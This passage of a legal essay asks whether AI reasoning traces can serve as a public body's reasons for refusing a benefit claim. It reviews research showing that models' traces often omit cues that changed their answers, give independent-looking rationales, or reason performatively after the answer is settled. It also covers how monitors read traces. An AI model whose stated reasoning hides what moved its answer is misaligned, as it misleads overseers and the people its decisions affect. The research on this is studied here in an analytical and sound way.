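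### Written before, but not necessarily relied on

The March trace passes the timing test because the model generated it before the answer. When a human official writes down reasons before announcing a decision, the timing is often good evidence that he relied on them. But an official who had already decided against Ms Doyle when he saw her four addresses could still write out a careful pension calculation before announcing the refusal.

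Something similar can happen with a model, because the prompt affects the answer directly as well as through the trace. The prompt alone may make a refusal very likely, and the model may then generate a calculation that leads to one. To show that the answer relied on the trace, one would need to know whether a different trace would have changed the answer. Researchers test this by editing traces, and a timestamp cannot show it. Occasionally the model visibly departs from its trace, as when it calculates that her income is below the limit and then refuses her anyway. Ping describes this kind of last-minute change of course.

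The census case shows that people, too, can have a reason on file before they announce a decision without having relied on that reason. The Justice Department's letter giving the stated reason was dated December 2017, three months before the Secretary announced his decision in March 2018. The challengers won because emails and other papers from the months before the letter showed that he had decided to add the question long before it arrived. A language model leaves no such correspondence, so any evidence that its trace was a rationalisation will have to come from outside the file.

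## Whose reasons they are when a model drafts or decides

Even a complete record of what influenced the model's output might not contain the council's reasons for refusing Ms Doyle. The duty to give reasons falls on whoever has the legal power to decide, and an official approved her refusal after the model recommended it. Whether the trace gives the council's reasons therefore depends on how the council divides the work. A model may decide alone, recommend an outcome for an official to approve, or write up the reasons for a decision an official has already made.

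### When the model decides alone

If nobody at the council considers a claim, the trace is the only reasoning on the file. It can count as the council's reasons only if the law treats the model's output as the council's decision. Sales thinks a public body should first ask whether it has the legal power to decide this way. English law generally lets a minister's officials exercise the minister's powers, but Sales warns against assuming this extends to an automated system. The same doubt applies where a statute lets a body delegate decisions to a person.

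Australian judges have disagreed about whether a decision needs a human mind behind it. *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, concerned a taxpayer who owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer typed details into a template for bulk letters, and the system sent a letter that the officer had not read. It stated that the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and it described this "payout figure" as including interest. Mr Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then told him that it was still considering whether to cancel the interest, and eventually cancelled very little.

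All three judges accepted that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt. Two still held that nobody had decided to cancel the interest, because such a decision required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of it, and the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the officer was following the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Otherwise, he warned, officials could disown their letters by pointing to what they had privately intended. He also thought the usual expectation that a decision involves human thought might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". One Australian statute, on business names, already let computer programs make decisions for an agency.

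The Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal, so the majority's view stands. The tax office has since endorsed that view. *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*, a note by the law firm Sladen Legal, calls this position "troubling".

On the majority's reasoning, a refusal that a model issued alone might not be a decision, unless a statute provided otherwise. Ms Doyle's claim would then be undecided, and she could ask the council to decide it. But the council could also disown an award that the model had made in her favour. The trace would not be a record of anyone's reasons, because there would be no decision to explain. Under Kerr's test, she would have a decision to challenge, but that would not show that anyone at the council shared the model's reasons. An English court need not follow either view, and the majority's may not apply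 widely, since it concerned a form letter and a single power to cancel interest.

### Data-protection law and the official's signature

Under data-protection law, the effect of the computer's output matters more than anyone's state of mind. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organization might try to avoid this rule by having someone else take the final step.

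The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) blocked one version of that escape in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA gave the woman her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise neither company could be made to explain the refusal, because the agency would not have decided anything and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

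By the same reasoning, a model's recommendation could count as the decision even though an official signs the refusal. Much would depend on how often officials depart from its recommendations. A council whose officials followed 99 recommendations in 100 would look a lot like SCHUFA's customers. But officials who checked properly would also agree often with a model that was usually right, so it would help to know whether they catch its mistakes. The gap that worried the court is also narrower in Ms Doyle's case, because one body holds both the model and the file.

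English courts need not follow EU rulings made after 2020, and the UK has since changed the rule. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system of safeguards, which does not apply to earlier decisions. The new section, headed *Automated individual decision-making*, works as follows:

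- Article 22A treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.
- Article 22B restricts such decisions where they use sensitive data, for instance about health.
- Article 22C entitles the person to information about the decision, and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

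Anyone applying the Article 22A test must consider, among other things, how far the body relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate matters such as someone's economic situation, reliability or movements. A model that treated Ms Doyle's four addresses as a sign of carelessness would be profiling her, and a remark in the trace might be her best evidence of it.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the Article 22C safeguards do not apply if a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. To avoid the safeguards, Ms Doyle's council has to say that the official really considered her claim, in which case the official's reasons are the ones that matter. If it says that the real reasons are in the trace, it comes close to admitting that the model decided alone. It can consistently say both only if the official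 read the trace and agreed with it.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Uber's €825 million fine to automated decisions under the EU's Article 22, and cites European regulators' guidance that human involvement must be more than "a token review". A fine does not by itself reverse any individual decision, so a person who wants a different outcome still has to challenge the decision in her own case.

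### When an official approves a recommendation

Ms Doyle's council and Nevada both use this arrangement. If the system shows the official the trace, it is material before her. If she reads it, checks it and agrees with it, it becomes part of her reasons. A trace left unread on a server is neither material before her nor part of her reasons.

English law allows officials to take advice as long as the adviser does not dictate the decision. Sales gives the example of a Home Secretary who improperly acted as a "rubber stamp" on the advice of others. On this account, an automated system could be lawful if the official can show that she exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. The approval on Ms Doyle's file, which gives a name and time, is very weak evidence of any of these.

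Records of what the official did would be more useful here than the trace. The system's logs might show whether she opened the trace, how long she spent on the file and how many others she approved in the same hour. How the body treats disagreement also matters. In Nevada, according to a description Pasquale quotes, a referee who disagrees with the draft revises it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. Those investigations could expose faults in the tool, but a referee can avoid an investigation by signing the draft unchanged.

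### Can an official adopt a model's reasons?

The argument for letting officials use reasons drafted by a model is that an official who checks a draft and agrees with it makes its reasons her own, even if she changes nothing. On this view, people can judge whether the reasons are good without knowing how the model produced them, and the model's only effect is to speed up the decision.

This argument does not cover a draft that goes out without a meaningful check. Such a draft may look transparent, but it does not disclose what determined the output, so it cannot serve the purpose of the duty to give reasons. To adopt a draft, the official must therefore compare it with the file and understand the system's limits. The body should test the system with the officials who will use it, to see whether they rely too much on its drafts. It could also plant errors in some drafts, and warn officials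 that it does so, to keep them alert.

Pasquale accepts automation for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as fishing licences, but in many other cases wants a human to do the reasoning in response to the applicant's arguments. Pasquale gives two replies to the objection that judges and ministers have always signed text that their staff drafted. First, a clerk applies the law to facts in a world the clerk has some experience of, whereas a model predicts the next token. Second, the law often requires the decision-maker to engage with the case personally, whoever wrote the draft.

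The second reply is based on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed development on land that Aboriginal women considered sacred. A statute required the minister to consider people's representations, and he had relied on a summary of them. Justice Burchett held that the minister must apply his own mind to the representations and "cannot simply rely on an assessment of their worth made by others".

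These two replies fit together less well than they appear to. If the decision-maker must engage with the file herself, a minister who relies entirely on a summary fails whether a clerk or a model wrote it. If she has studied the file, she could take her wording from either. The clerk's human experience matters mainly where the law lets the minister leave some of the work to others. Pasquale allows for this, and would not make a minister read every page of a 700-page submission. But somebody ought to have engaged with the pages she skipped, and a model may not be an adequate substitute for that person.

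*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that the British Home Office uses AI tools in every asylum decision, one of which summarises the claimant's case. The department does not tell claimants about it, and its experts checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July. An official who also reads the interview can form her own view of it, but one who reads only the summary is in much the same position as the minister in *Tickner*. A trace from the summarising model would not contain the official's reasons, but it might mention an important passage that the summary left out.

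Both sides accept that it is very hard to tell afterwards whether an official thought about a case or just signed. Pasquale mentions a proposal for "thoughtfulness audits", along with its author's doubts about how to define rubber-stamping and what the audits would cost. The practical disagreement is therefore about who should lose when there is no evidence either way. If a court presumes that officials have done their job, it will treat nearly every signature as adoption and the conditions will mean little, whereas requiring the body to prove adoption would achieve most of what Pasquale argues for. The case for adoption seems right in principle, but only because of its conditions, and nothing on Ms Doyle's file shows that her council met them.

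### What the official must find out about the model

An official who thinks for herself may still know too little about the model that advises her. English law already has a duty to inquire, from the House of Lords' 1976 decision in *Tameside*. A newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools and abandon an approved plan to replace them. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate, so the Secretary of State doubted that the council could select pupils in time and ordered it to carry out the plan. Lord Diplock asked whether the Secretary of State had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The Secretary of State had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

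Huq argues that this duty applies to AI advice. When AI materially influences a decision, the official should inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. How thoroughly she must inquire depends on the statute and on how heavily she relies on the system.

The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether the current standard of review is strict enough for this. Under that standard, courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries had given it the information it needed. Huq replies that the standard can stay as it is, because what a rational decision requires varies with the circumstances. An authority that relies heavily on a model may need evidence that the model is reliable before it can decide rationally.

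A trace adds little to such an inquiry because it concerns only one case. An official could read a hundred traces and still not know how often the model misreads a pension figure, though she might learn that from the council's test results. The duty would probably require less in Ms Doyle's case, where the official could check the sum against the form in a few minutes, than in an asylum case where the model had assessed someone's credibility. But the duty gives appellants a ground of challenge that doesn't require them to prove what caused the model's output.

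### Human involvement in American law

Pasquale notes that American law lacks the British and Australian doctrine against fettering discretion, which can apply to officials who rely too heavily on technology. American requirements for human involvement therefore have to come mainly from the duties to consider and explain. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, derive several such requirements from existing law on rulemaking. An agency that uses a language model must justify that choice, as it already must with mathematical models. It would have to explain how it selected and prompted the model and why it considers the results reliable. The agency must also deliberate, because the Administrative Procedure Act lets it adopt rules only after considering the relevant material. One appeal court has said that relying on "severely skewed staff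 summaries" of public comments may breach this duty, and a model's summary could be just as skewed.

Ascher and Lewis consider a plan by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations. The plan gave a person twelve minutes to review an AI-generated proposal. They think an agency that rubber-stamped such proposals would abdicate its duties and risk a ruling that its reasons were contrived. They call their analysis provisional and accept that rubber-stamping on this scale may prove unrealistic. The analysis also applies only partly to individual claims, because twelve minutes might be plenty for checking one pension calculation.

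All this is compatible with Jones and Ünel's forecast that courts will rarely look into AI's role in a well-explained rule. Even if the law requires officials to deliberate, the presumption in *Morgan* against questioning them can stop challengers from proving that they didn't. DOGE's plan came to light after the Washington Post obtained a copy. Someone appealing a single benefit refusal is unlikely to have that kind of help, so the duty to deliberate may protect her least in the worst cases of neglect.

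### When an official decides and the model writes the reasons

Suppose instead that an official had studied Ms Doyle's form, decided to refuse her and asked the model to write the letter. The trace would record how the model composed a letter for a result the official had supplied. It would not be the official's reasons, or material she had before her when she decided. A reader could easily mistake it for deliberation, because a model told to justify a refusal may still write out a calculation as though the outcome were open.

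The prompt would be much better evidence than the trace. If the official gave the model both pension figures and told it that they exceeded the limit, the letter states her reasons, and the model did little more than write them up. If she typed only "refuse this claim", the model chose the ground for refusal. That would resemble the search for a rationale in the census case, but the letter would go out with the decision, so the rules against after-the-fact reasons might not apply.

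A computer can also take the official's place in this arrangement. A body might use a scoring system to make the decision and a language model to put the result into words. The trace then comes from a model that had no part in the decision. Sales would give courts some room to accept later explanations of automated decisions, since the systems may be unable to give reasons at the time. But courts should examine these explanations with particular care where the responsible official cannot say why the system reached its result. A fluent letter from a second model would not enable her to explain the score.

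## Whether traces leave out what moved the answer

When an official signs a refusal without checking it, anything that influenced the model's answer also influenced the decision. The important premise in Ms Doyle's case is then the second, that the trace accurately reports those influences. Researchers have tested this mainly by adding a cue to a question and checking whether the trace mentions it. Traces often leave the cue out, but the measured rate depends heavily on the cue, the model and what the researchers count as a mention.

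### What faithfulness means

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definition, under which an explanation is faithful if it matches the model's true reasoning process. An appellant only needs to know whether a particular fact in her file moved the answer and, if it did, whether the trace reports this. A fact moved the answer if changing that fact alone would have made the answer more or less likely. A trace is faithful about a fact if it gives the fact as a reason when, and only when, the fact moved the answer. It can therefore fail by citing a fact that had no effect or by omitting one that did, and hint tests detect the omissions.

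Plausibility is how convincing a trace looks to its reader, and accuracy is whether the result is correct. If Ms Doyle's pensions exceed the limit but her four addresses pushed the model towards refusal, the answer is accurate, but a trace that omits the addresses is unfaithful.

Monitorability is a looser standard than faithfulness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines it as whether a monitor, such as a second model, can infer particular properties of a model's behaviour from its trace. Suppose Ms Doyle's trace dwelt on how carelessly she might have filled in her form but left out her moves. An alert reader could infer that something besides income had influenced the decision, even though the trace did not identify it.

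### How the hint test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a typical version of the test:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Give it the same question with a cue that points to a particular wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed to the option in the cue.
4. Check whether the trace from the second run acknowledges the cue.

The measure is the share of influenced cases in which the trace acknowledges the cue:

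rate = (influenced cases whose trace acknowledges the cue) ÷ (all influenced cases)

Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions, the cue changes 40 answers, and 10 of those 40 traces mention it. The rate of mention is 10 ÷ 40, or 25 per cent. The calculation excludes the other 60 questions because the cue had no visible effect on their answers, so there was no effect to mention in the traces.

In this example, 30 traces in 100 omit an influence. If the cue had changed only four answers and one of those traces had mentioned it, the mention rate would still be 25 per cent, but only three traces in 100 would omit an influence. Anyone who cites a mention rate should therefore also say how often the cue changed the answer.

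The test's advantage is that the researcher knows what changed the answer, because the cue is the only difference between the two prompts. Nobody knows what caused Ms Doyle's refusal in this way. A model's answers can also vary by chance between runs, so Young used settings that remove most of this variation.

### Early results

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young, they biased prompts towards particular answers, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority or by using worked examples in which the correct option followed a pattern. The bias changed the models' answers, but their explanations rarely mentioned it.

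Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason before answering. According to Young, it used six types of cue, and when a cue influenced the answer, the trace mentioned it 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of completeness. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly, then produced no more improvement.

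### Twelve open-weight models

*Lie to Me* extended the Anthropic test to 12 open-weight models from nine families, which makes it more relevant to a council that runs its own model. Young asked each model 498 questions on academic subjects, without a cue and then with each of six types of cue, in 41,832 runs. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the trace acknowledged the cue in 69.7 per cent of them. The rates for five of the cues were as follows.

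| Cue | What the prompt added | Influenced cases | Trace acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | A claim that the model had chosen this option before | 650 | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A claim that a Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A data tag that lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grading | A claim that an automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
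| Leaked answer | A claim that this option came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The sixth cue, which always put the suggested option first, changed few answers, and Young left it out of these rates.

Traces most often omitted the cues that applied social pressure, though Young had expected them to omit the subtler ones most. Young suggests that training may discourage models from expressing deference to others and encourage them to flag rule-breaking, but the experiment did not test this.

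The rate varied even more between models than between cues, from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which a council could run itself, scored 84.9 per cent overall but only 16.7 per cent on the earlier-answer cue. A council that chose it for its average would be badly misled about how its traces handle an earlier decision on the file.

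### The trace compared with the visible answer

An appellant usually sees a letter, which is closer to the model's visible answer than to its trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took the same runs and searched the trace and the answer separately for words connected with the cue. Of 10,506 cases in which a model had followed the cue:

- 55.4 per cent had such words only in the trace;
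- 32.4 per cent had them in both the trace and the answer;
- 11.8 per cent had them in neither;
- 0.5 per cent had them only in the answer.

The models again varied widely. The cue appeared in the trace but not in the answer in 94.7 per cent of cases for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B. None of gpt-oss-120b's 819 answers mentioned a cue, although 93.0 per cent of its traces did.

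These figures should be discounted somewhat, because many of the answers that left out the cue were a single letter and could not have mentioned anything. The search terms also included ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which a trace of several thousand words could easily contain by chance. The true share of cases in which neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged the cue may therefore be well above 11.8 per cent.

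In a rarer type of case, which is more relevant to a refusal letter, the model's answer gives a reason that is missing from its trace. In one example, a cue suggested the option that diabetic patients are less prone to deposits on their catheters. In its trace, DeepSeek-R1 found support for a different option, but its visible answer chose the suggested one and justified it with an explanation about dilute urine that appeared nowhere in the trace. A letter produced this way would give Ms Doyle a reason that the model composed only after it had settled on a refusal. The trace would expose the mismatch, so she has a strong reason to ask for it even if it is incomplete.

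### What counts as a mention

Someone has to decide whether each trace acknowledges the cue, and the result depends greatly on how they do it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases from *Lie to Me*. A search for set phrases gave a rate of 74.4 per cent. The same search, with a panel of three models to judge the traces it did not match, gave 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 alone gave 69.7 per cent. (The first figure is doubtful, because the paper's breakdown by type of cue implies about 82 per cent for the phrase search.)

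The gap was widest for the expert-opinion cue, where the search with the panel found an acknowledgment in 97.3 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 53.9 per cent. In 883 of the 885 cases where the two methods disagreed, only the search with the panel counted an acknowledgment. In an example Young gives, the model notes in its trace that the professor suggested option B, analyses the chemistry and says it also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment because the trace mentions the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the model presents the chemistry as its reason. Young considers both readings defensible.

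The choice of method can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the search with the panel and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8 per cent under one and 74.8 per cent under the other, compared with 39 per cent in Anthropic's study. The gap with Anthropic's study also came from differences in the wording of the cues and perhaps in the version of the model. Young had no human judgments to compare the methods with.

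*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) uses a different test, counting a response as acknowledging the cue if it contains any expression from a list that includes "notice", "observe" and "I see that". A careful trace might well contain one of these without referring to the cue.

A tribunal would face the same difficulty with a real trace. Suppose Ms Doyle's trace mentioned her four addresses in three years, then added up her pensions and gave too high an income as the reason for the decision. Her adviser could argue that the addresses must have mattered because the model mentioned them, and the council could reply that the trace merely listed the facts on her form. The tribunal could not tell from the text alone which of them was right.

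### Omission or unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava dispute the usual interpretation of the hint test. They argue that a trace is bound to leave things out because it compresses a very complex calculation into a few paragraphs. An omission may show that the trace is incomplete without showing that its contents are false.

They tested three small models and found, as others had, that most traces omitted an influential cue. The share was at least 80 per cent in every setting. They then generated many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one trace in a given number would mention the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90 per cent with 16 traces for one model but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two. When the cue was a data tag or a visual mark beside the suggested option, extra traces made little difference. The pair also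 report that some traces that omitted the cue still carried part of its influence to the answer.

The figure of nearly 90 per cent is possible even if most traces leave out the cue. If each trace had a one-in-eight chance of mentioning the cue, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 1 − (7/8)^16, or about 88 per cent. Ms Doyle's file contains one trace, and it does not help her that another might have mentioned her addresses.

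The difference between an incomplete trace and a false one matters in law. If a trace gives income as a reason for a refusal, and income really was a reason, an American claim of pretext would usually fail even if the trace left out other reasons. But under the English rule against irrelevant considerations, an incomplete trace could mislead a court as badly as a false one.

Researchers have not agreed on how to tell which measure is right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes attempts to check the measures against expert-labelled traces, or on tasks where the output reveals which steps the model must have taken. It warns that these standards are specific to particular tasks, and that training a model to do better on one measure may not improve its scores on others.

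### A test on a frontier model

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, includes a test similar to the hint test. OpenAI changes something in the model's task, for instance by adding a hint, and uses a second model to judge whether the change influenced the answer. The score combines how often the second model detects a real influence with how often it correctly finds none, so it can't be compared with the percentages above.

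When the monitor could see the trace but not the answer, it did worse on GPT-6 Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across most trace lengths. OpenAI attributes this mostly to shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly so. The gap largely closed for longer traces, except on two sets of tasks. In one of them, a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion", the added material shifted the overall pattern of the model's answers while the trace contained "an independent-looking rationale".

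This pattern should worry an appellant most, because someone reading the trace would find nothing missing. The influence also made some answers more likely without necessarily determining any single one. If moving home frequently had a similar effect on housing benefit decisions, even the council might be unable to identify the claimants who lost because of it.

In contrast to Young's result, GPT-6 Astra's final answers to the same health questions cited the added material more often than its predecessor's did. A final answer can therefore improve in this respect while the trace gets worse, so an appellant should compare the two instead of assuming that the trace is always the fuller record. OpenAI can make this comparison because it has the raw traces, but a council that rents the model cannot.

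### How far a planted cue resembles a fact about a claimant

Most of these cues name the answer, as when a line says that a professor chose option B, whereas a claimant's nationality or postcode suggests a refusal only through some association that the model has learned. A postcode has legitimate uses in a benefit file, so a trace may mention it even if it was not a reason for the decision. The test questions also have correct answers, while an official assessing credibility may have to choose between two lawful outcomes.

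Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested models on material closer to a real case file in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with material that revealed the user's outlook. Some prompts summarised the outlook in a sentence or two. Others contained raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. The researchers also varied whether the material appeared in the user's message or in the result of a search or other tool.

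The researchers required the trace to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user, so a mention alone did not count. Traces from all 15 models did this less often when the model had to infer the user's outlook, and less often when the material came through a tool. The difference for inferred outlooks persisted when the researchers compared summaries and raw material that models had rated about equally clear. A benefit system that retrieves an applicant's records and leaves the model to draw inferences from them combines both conditions.

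This suggests that traces may omit the influence of a nationality or postcode more often than they omit the blunt cues in *Lie to Me*. However, Gema and colleagues studied the preferences of the person asking the question, and a model's tendency to please that person may not carry over to facts about someone else. Measuring the size of the effect would require an experiment on decisions about people, or one that changes a single fact in a real file.

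Two of the cues in *Lie to Me* have close counterparts in an administrative file. The claim that the model had given a certain answer before resembles a note of an earlier refusal, which a model would read if a council used one to reconsider its own decision. The professor's opinion resembles a comment from a caseworker or doctor. The traces acknowledged these two cues least often, so an appellant who has already been through reconsideration has particular reason to doubt a trace that doesn't mention the first decision.

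Instructing a model to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source may not solve the problem for a council. When Gema and colleagues tried this, the gap between the user's message and the tool result narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because silent influence from the user's message increased. Telling the models that someone would review their reasoning did not reliably help either. More extensive reasoning reduced silent influence in both gpt-oss models but had no clear effect in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

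### What a rate proves in one appeal

Suppose that Ms Doyle's trace does not mention her addresses, and that in a hint test, the same model's traces mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where the researcher knew it had changed the answer. Her adviser could not infer from this a 75 per cent chance that her trace omits the addresses' influence, because it is still in dispute whether the addresses changed the answer at all.

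Suppose that frequent moves influenced 20 of 100 refusals like hers. If 25 per cent of the traces for those 20 refusals mention the moves, five do and 15 do not. Suppose also that none of the other 80 traces mentions them. Then 95 traces leave out the moves, and in 15 of those cases, or about 16 per cent, the moves influenced the refusal. Finding no mention of the moves in a trace therefore lowers the probability that they influenced the refusal only slightly, from 20 per cent to about 16 per cent.

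If a model mentioned the addresses nine times in ten when they influenced its answer, only two of 82 silent traces, or about 2 per cent, would omit an influence. The council could then reasonably argue that the addresses played no part. But a general average, such as the 69.7 per cent in *Lie to Me*, would not be enough to support that argument. The council would need a rate for its own model, measured with cues similar to a claimant's address history and a strict enough test of what counts as a mention.

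The starting figure of 20 in 100 is invented. The real figure would have to come from evidence about how the council's model treats people who move often, not from a hint test. If that evidence showed a strong effect, a trace that didn't mention moving would do little to rebut it. If it showed no effect, Ms Doyle could not cast doubt on her refusal just by citing research in which other models' traces left out other cues.

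She would be in a much better position if the trace treated her moves as a sign that she had filled in the form carelessly. A trace that doesn't mention the moves is expected if they had no effect on the model, and quite often even if they did. But a remark about carelessness would be hard to explain unless the model had connected her moves with the reliability of her form. Its presence would still not prove that it changed the outcome. Researchers investigate that in other ways, such as cutting traces short or inserting errors into them.

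## When a trace shapes the answer, and what weakens the link

If the trace in Ms Doyle's case described her frequent moves as a sign of carelessness, her adviser would want to know whether the answer depended on that remark. The remark could come before the answer without affecting it, so researchers test for dependence by altering traces and examining the model's internal state as it writes. They find that models rely heavily on their traces for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

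### Cutting traces short and inserting mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a large model of the time on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace after its first sentence, then after its second and so on, and each time asked the model to answer from what remained. A model that gives the same answer without a trace does not need the trace. The trace changed the final answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems.

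They also replaced a sentence in the trace with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30 per cent of an invented population own a television and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four, so 7.2 per cent of the population have at least four. The researchers changed 24 to 20. The model calculated 6 per cent, found that this was not an option, and chose 4.67 per cent. It followed the altered text even though the correct figure was still in the question.

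Two further checks favour the trace as evidence because they suggest that its content accounts for the benefit of reasoning. Replacing the trace with rows of dots brought no gain in accuracy, so the benefit did not come merely from extra computing time. Rewording the trace made little difference, which counts against a code hidden in the phrasing.

But an answer can depend on an unfaithful trace. Suppose again that one pension figure on Ms Doyle's form is ambiguous, and that her moves made the model choose the higher reading. If an engineer changed the trace to the lower figure, the model might well award the benefit. The answer would then depend on the trace, even though the trace omitted the reason for the higher figure. A trace can also be faithful when the answer doesn't depend on it. A model that can add two pensions without writing anything may still write down the sum it actually used.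 Lanham and colleagues accept both points.

They also found that larger models relied less on their traces for most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examines whether their findings on size hold for other models. As its title suggests, a low score may partly reflect ability, since a model that can answer without a trace relies less on it.

### Harder tasks

Lanham and colleagues asked for the final answer in a separate turn, so the model could work it out again from the question. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, prevented this. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often three small models followed the error, as a share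 of cases.

| Task | Gemma 2 (9B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Knowledge questions | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

On school maths, Gemma silently ignored the error 94.5 per cent of the time. The two researchers checked whether the kind of error explained the difference, because at first they had altered numbers only in the maths problems. They found that difficulty mattered far more. False statements in words misled Gemma on school maths in 6.5 per cent of cases, while altered numbers in harder, multi-step arithmetic misled it in 64.5 per cent.

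Difficulty here is relative to the model. Jia and Mu judged it by how often the model answered correctly. If a council upgraded to a more capable model, the new model might therefore not need its trace for the same claims.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the trend. When two people checked a random sample, Gemma had followed the error in 24 per cent of the hard-reasoning cases, compared with 44 per cent according to the automatic labels. That was still more than for knowledge questions (15 per cent) or school maths (none). The DeepSeek model, the only one of the three with special training in reasoning, does not fully fit the trend. Jia and Mu altered the steps it wrote after its main reasoning, so its figures may not apply to the trace itself.

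### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict a model's answer from the numbers inside the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied probes at successive points in the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, both far larger than Jia and Mu's models. They also cut the traces short and required an answer, and they had another model judge whether the text so far indicated an answer.

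On general knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers usually matched the model's final choice long before the reader could tell what it would be. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe was at least 90 per cent confident throughout. In one of these, about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but its internal confidence did not change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

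On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started low and rose along with the reader's, so the written reasoning seemed to help produce the answer. The difference between knowledge and science questions was larger for DeepSeek-R1 than for gpt-oss-120b. On a measure where zero means that the text keeps pace with the probe, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science ones, while gpt-oss-120b scored 0.435 and 0.227. A council that ran gpt-oss-120b could not assume that the model's traces kept pace with the probe, even on hard cases.

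DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation in about 2 per cent of steps when it was confident throughout, and in 4.5 per cent otherwise. So if the model returned to the ambiguous pension figure in Ms Doyle's trace and interpreted it differently, that would be some evidence that it had been undecided. But Boppana and colleagues warn that when a model settles on an answer early, its trace may be unreliable for "auditing why a decision was made".

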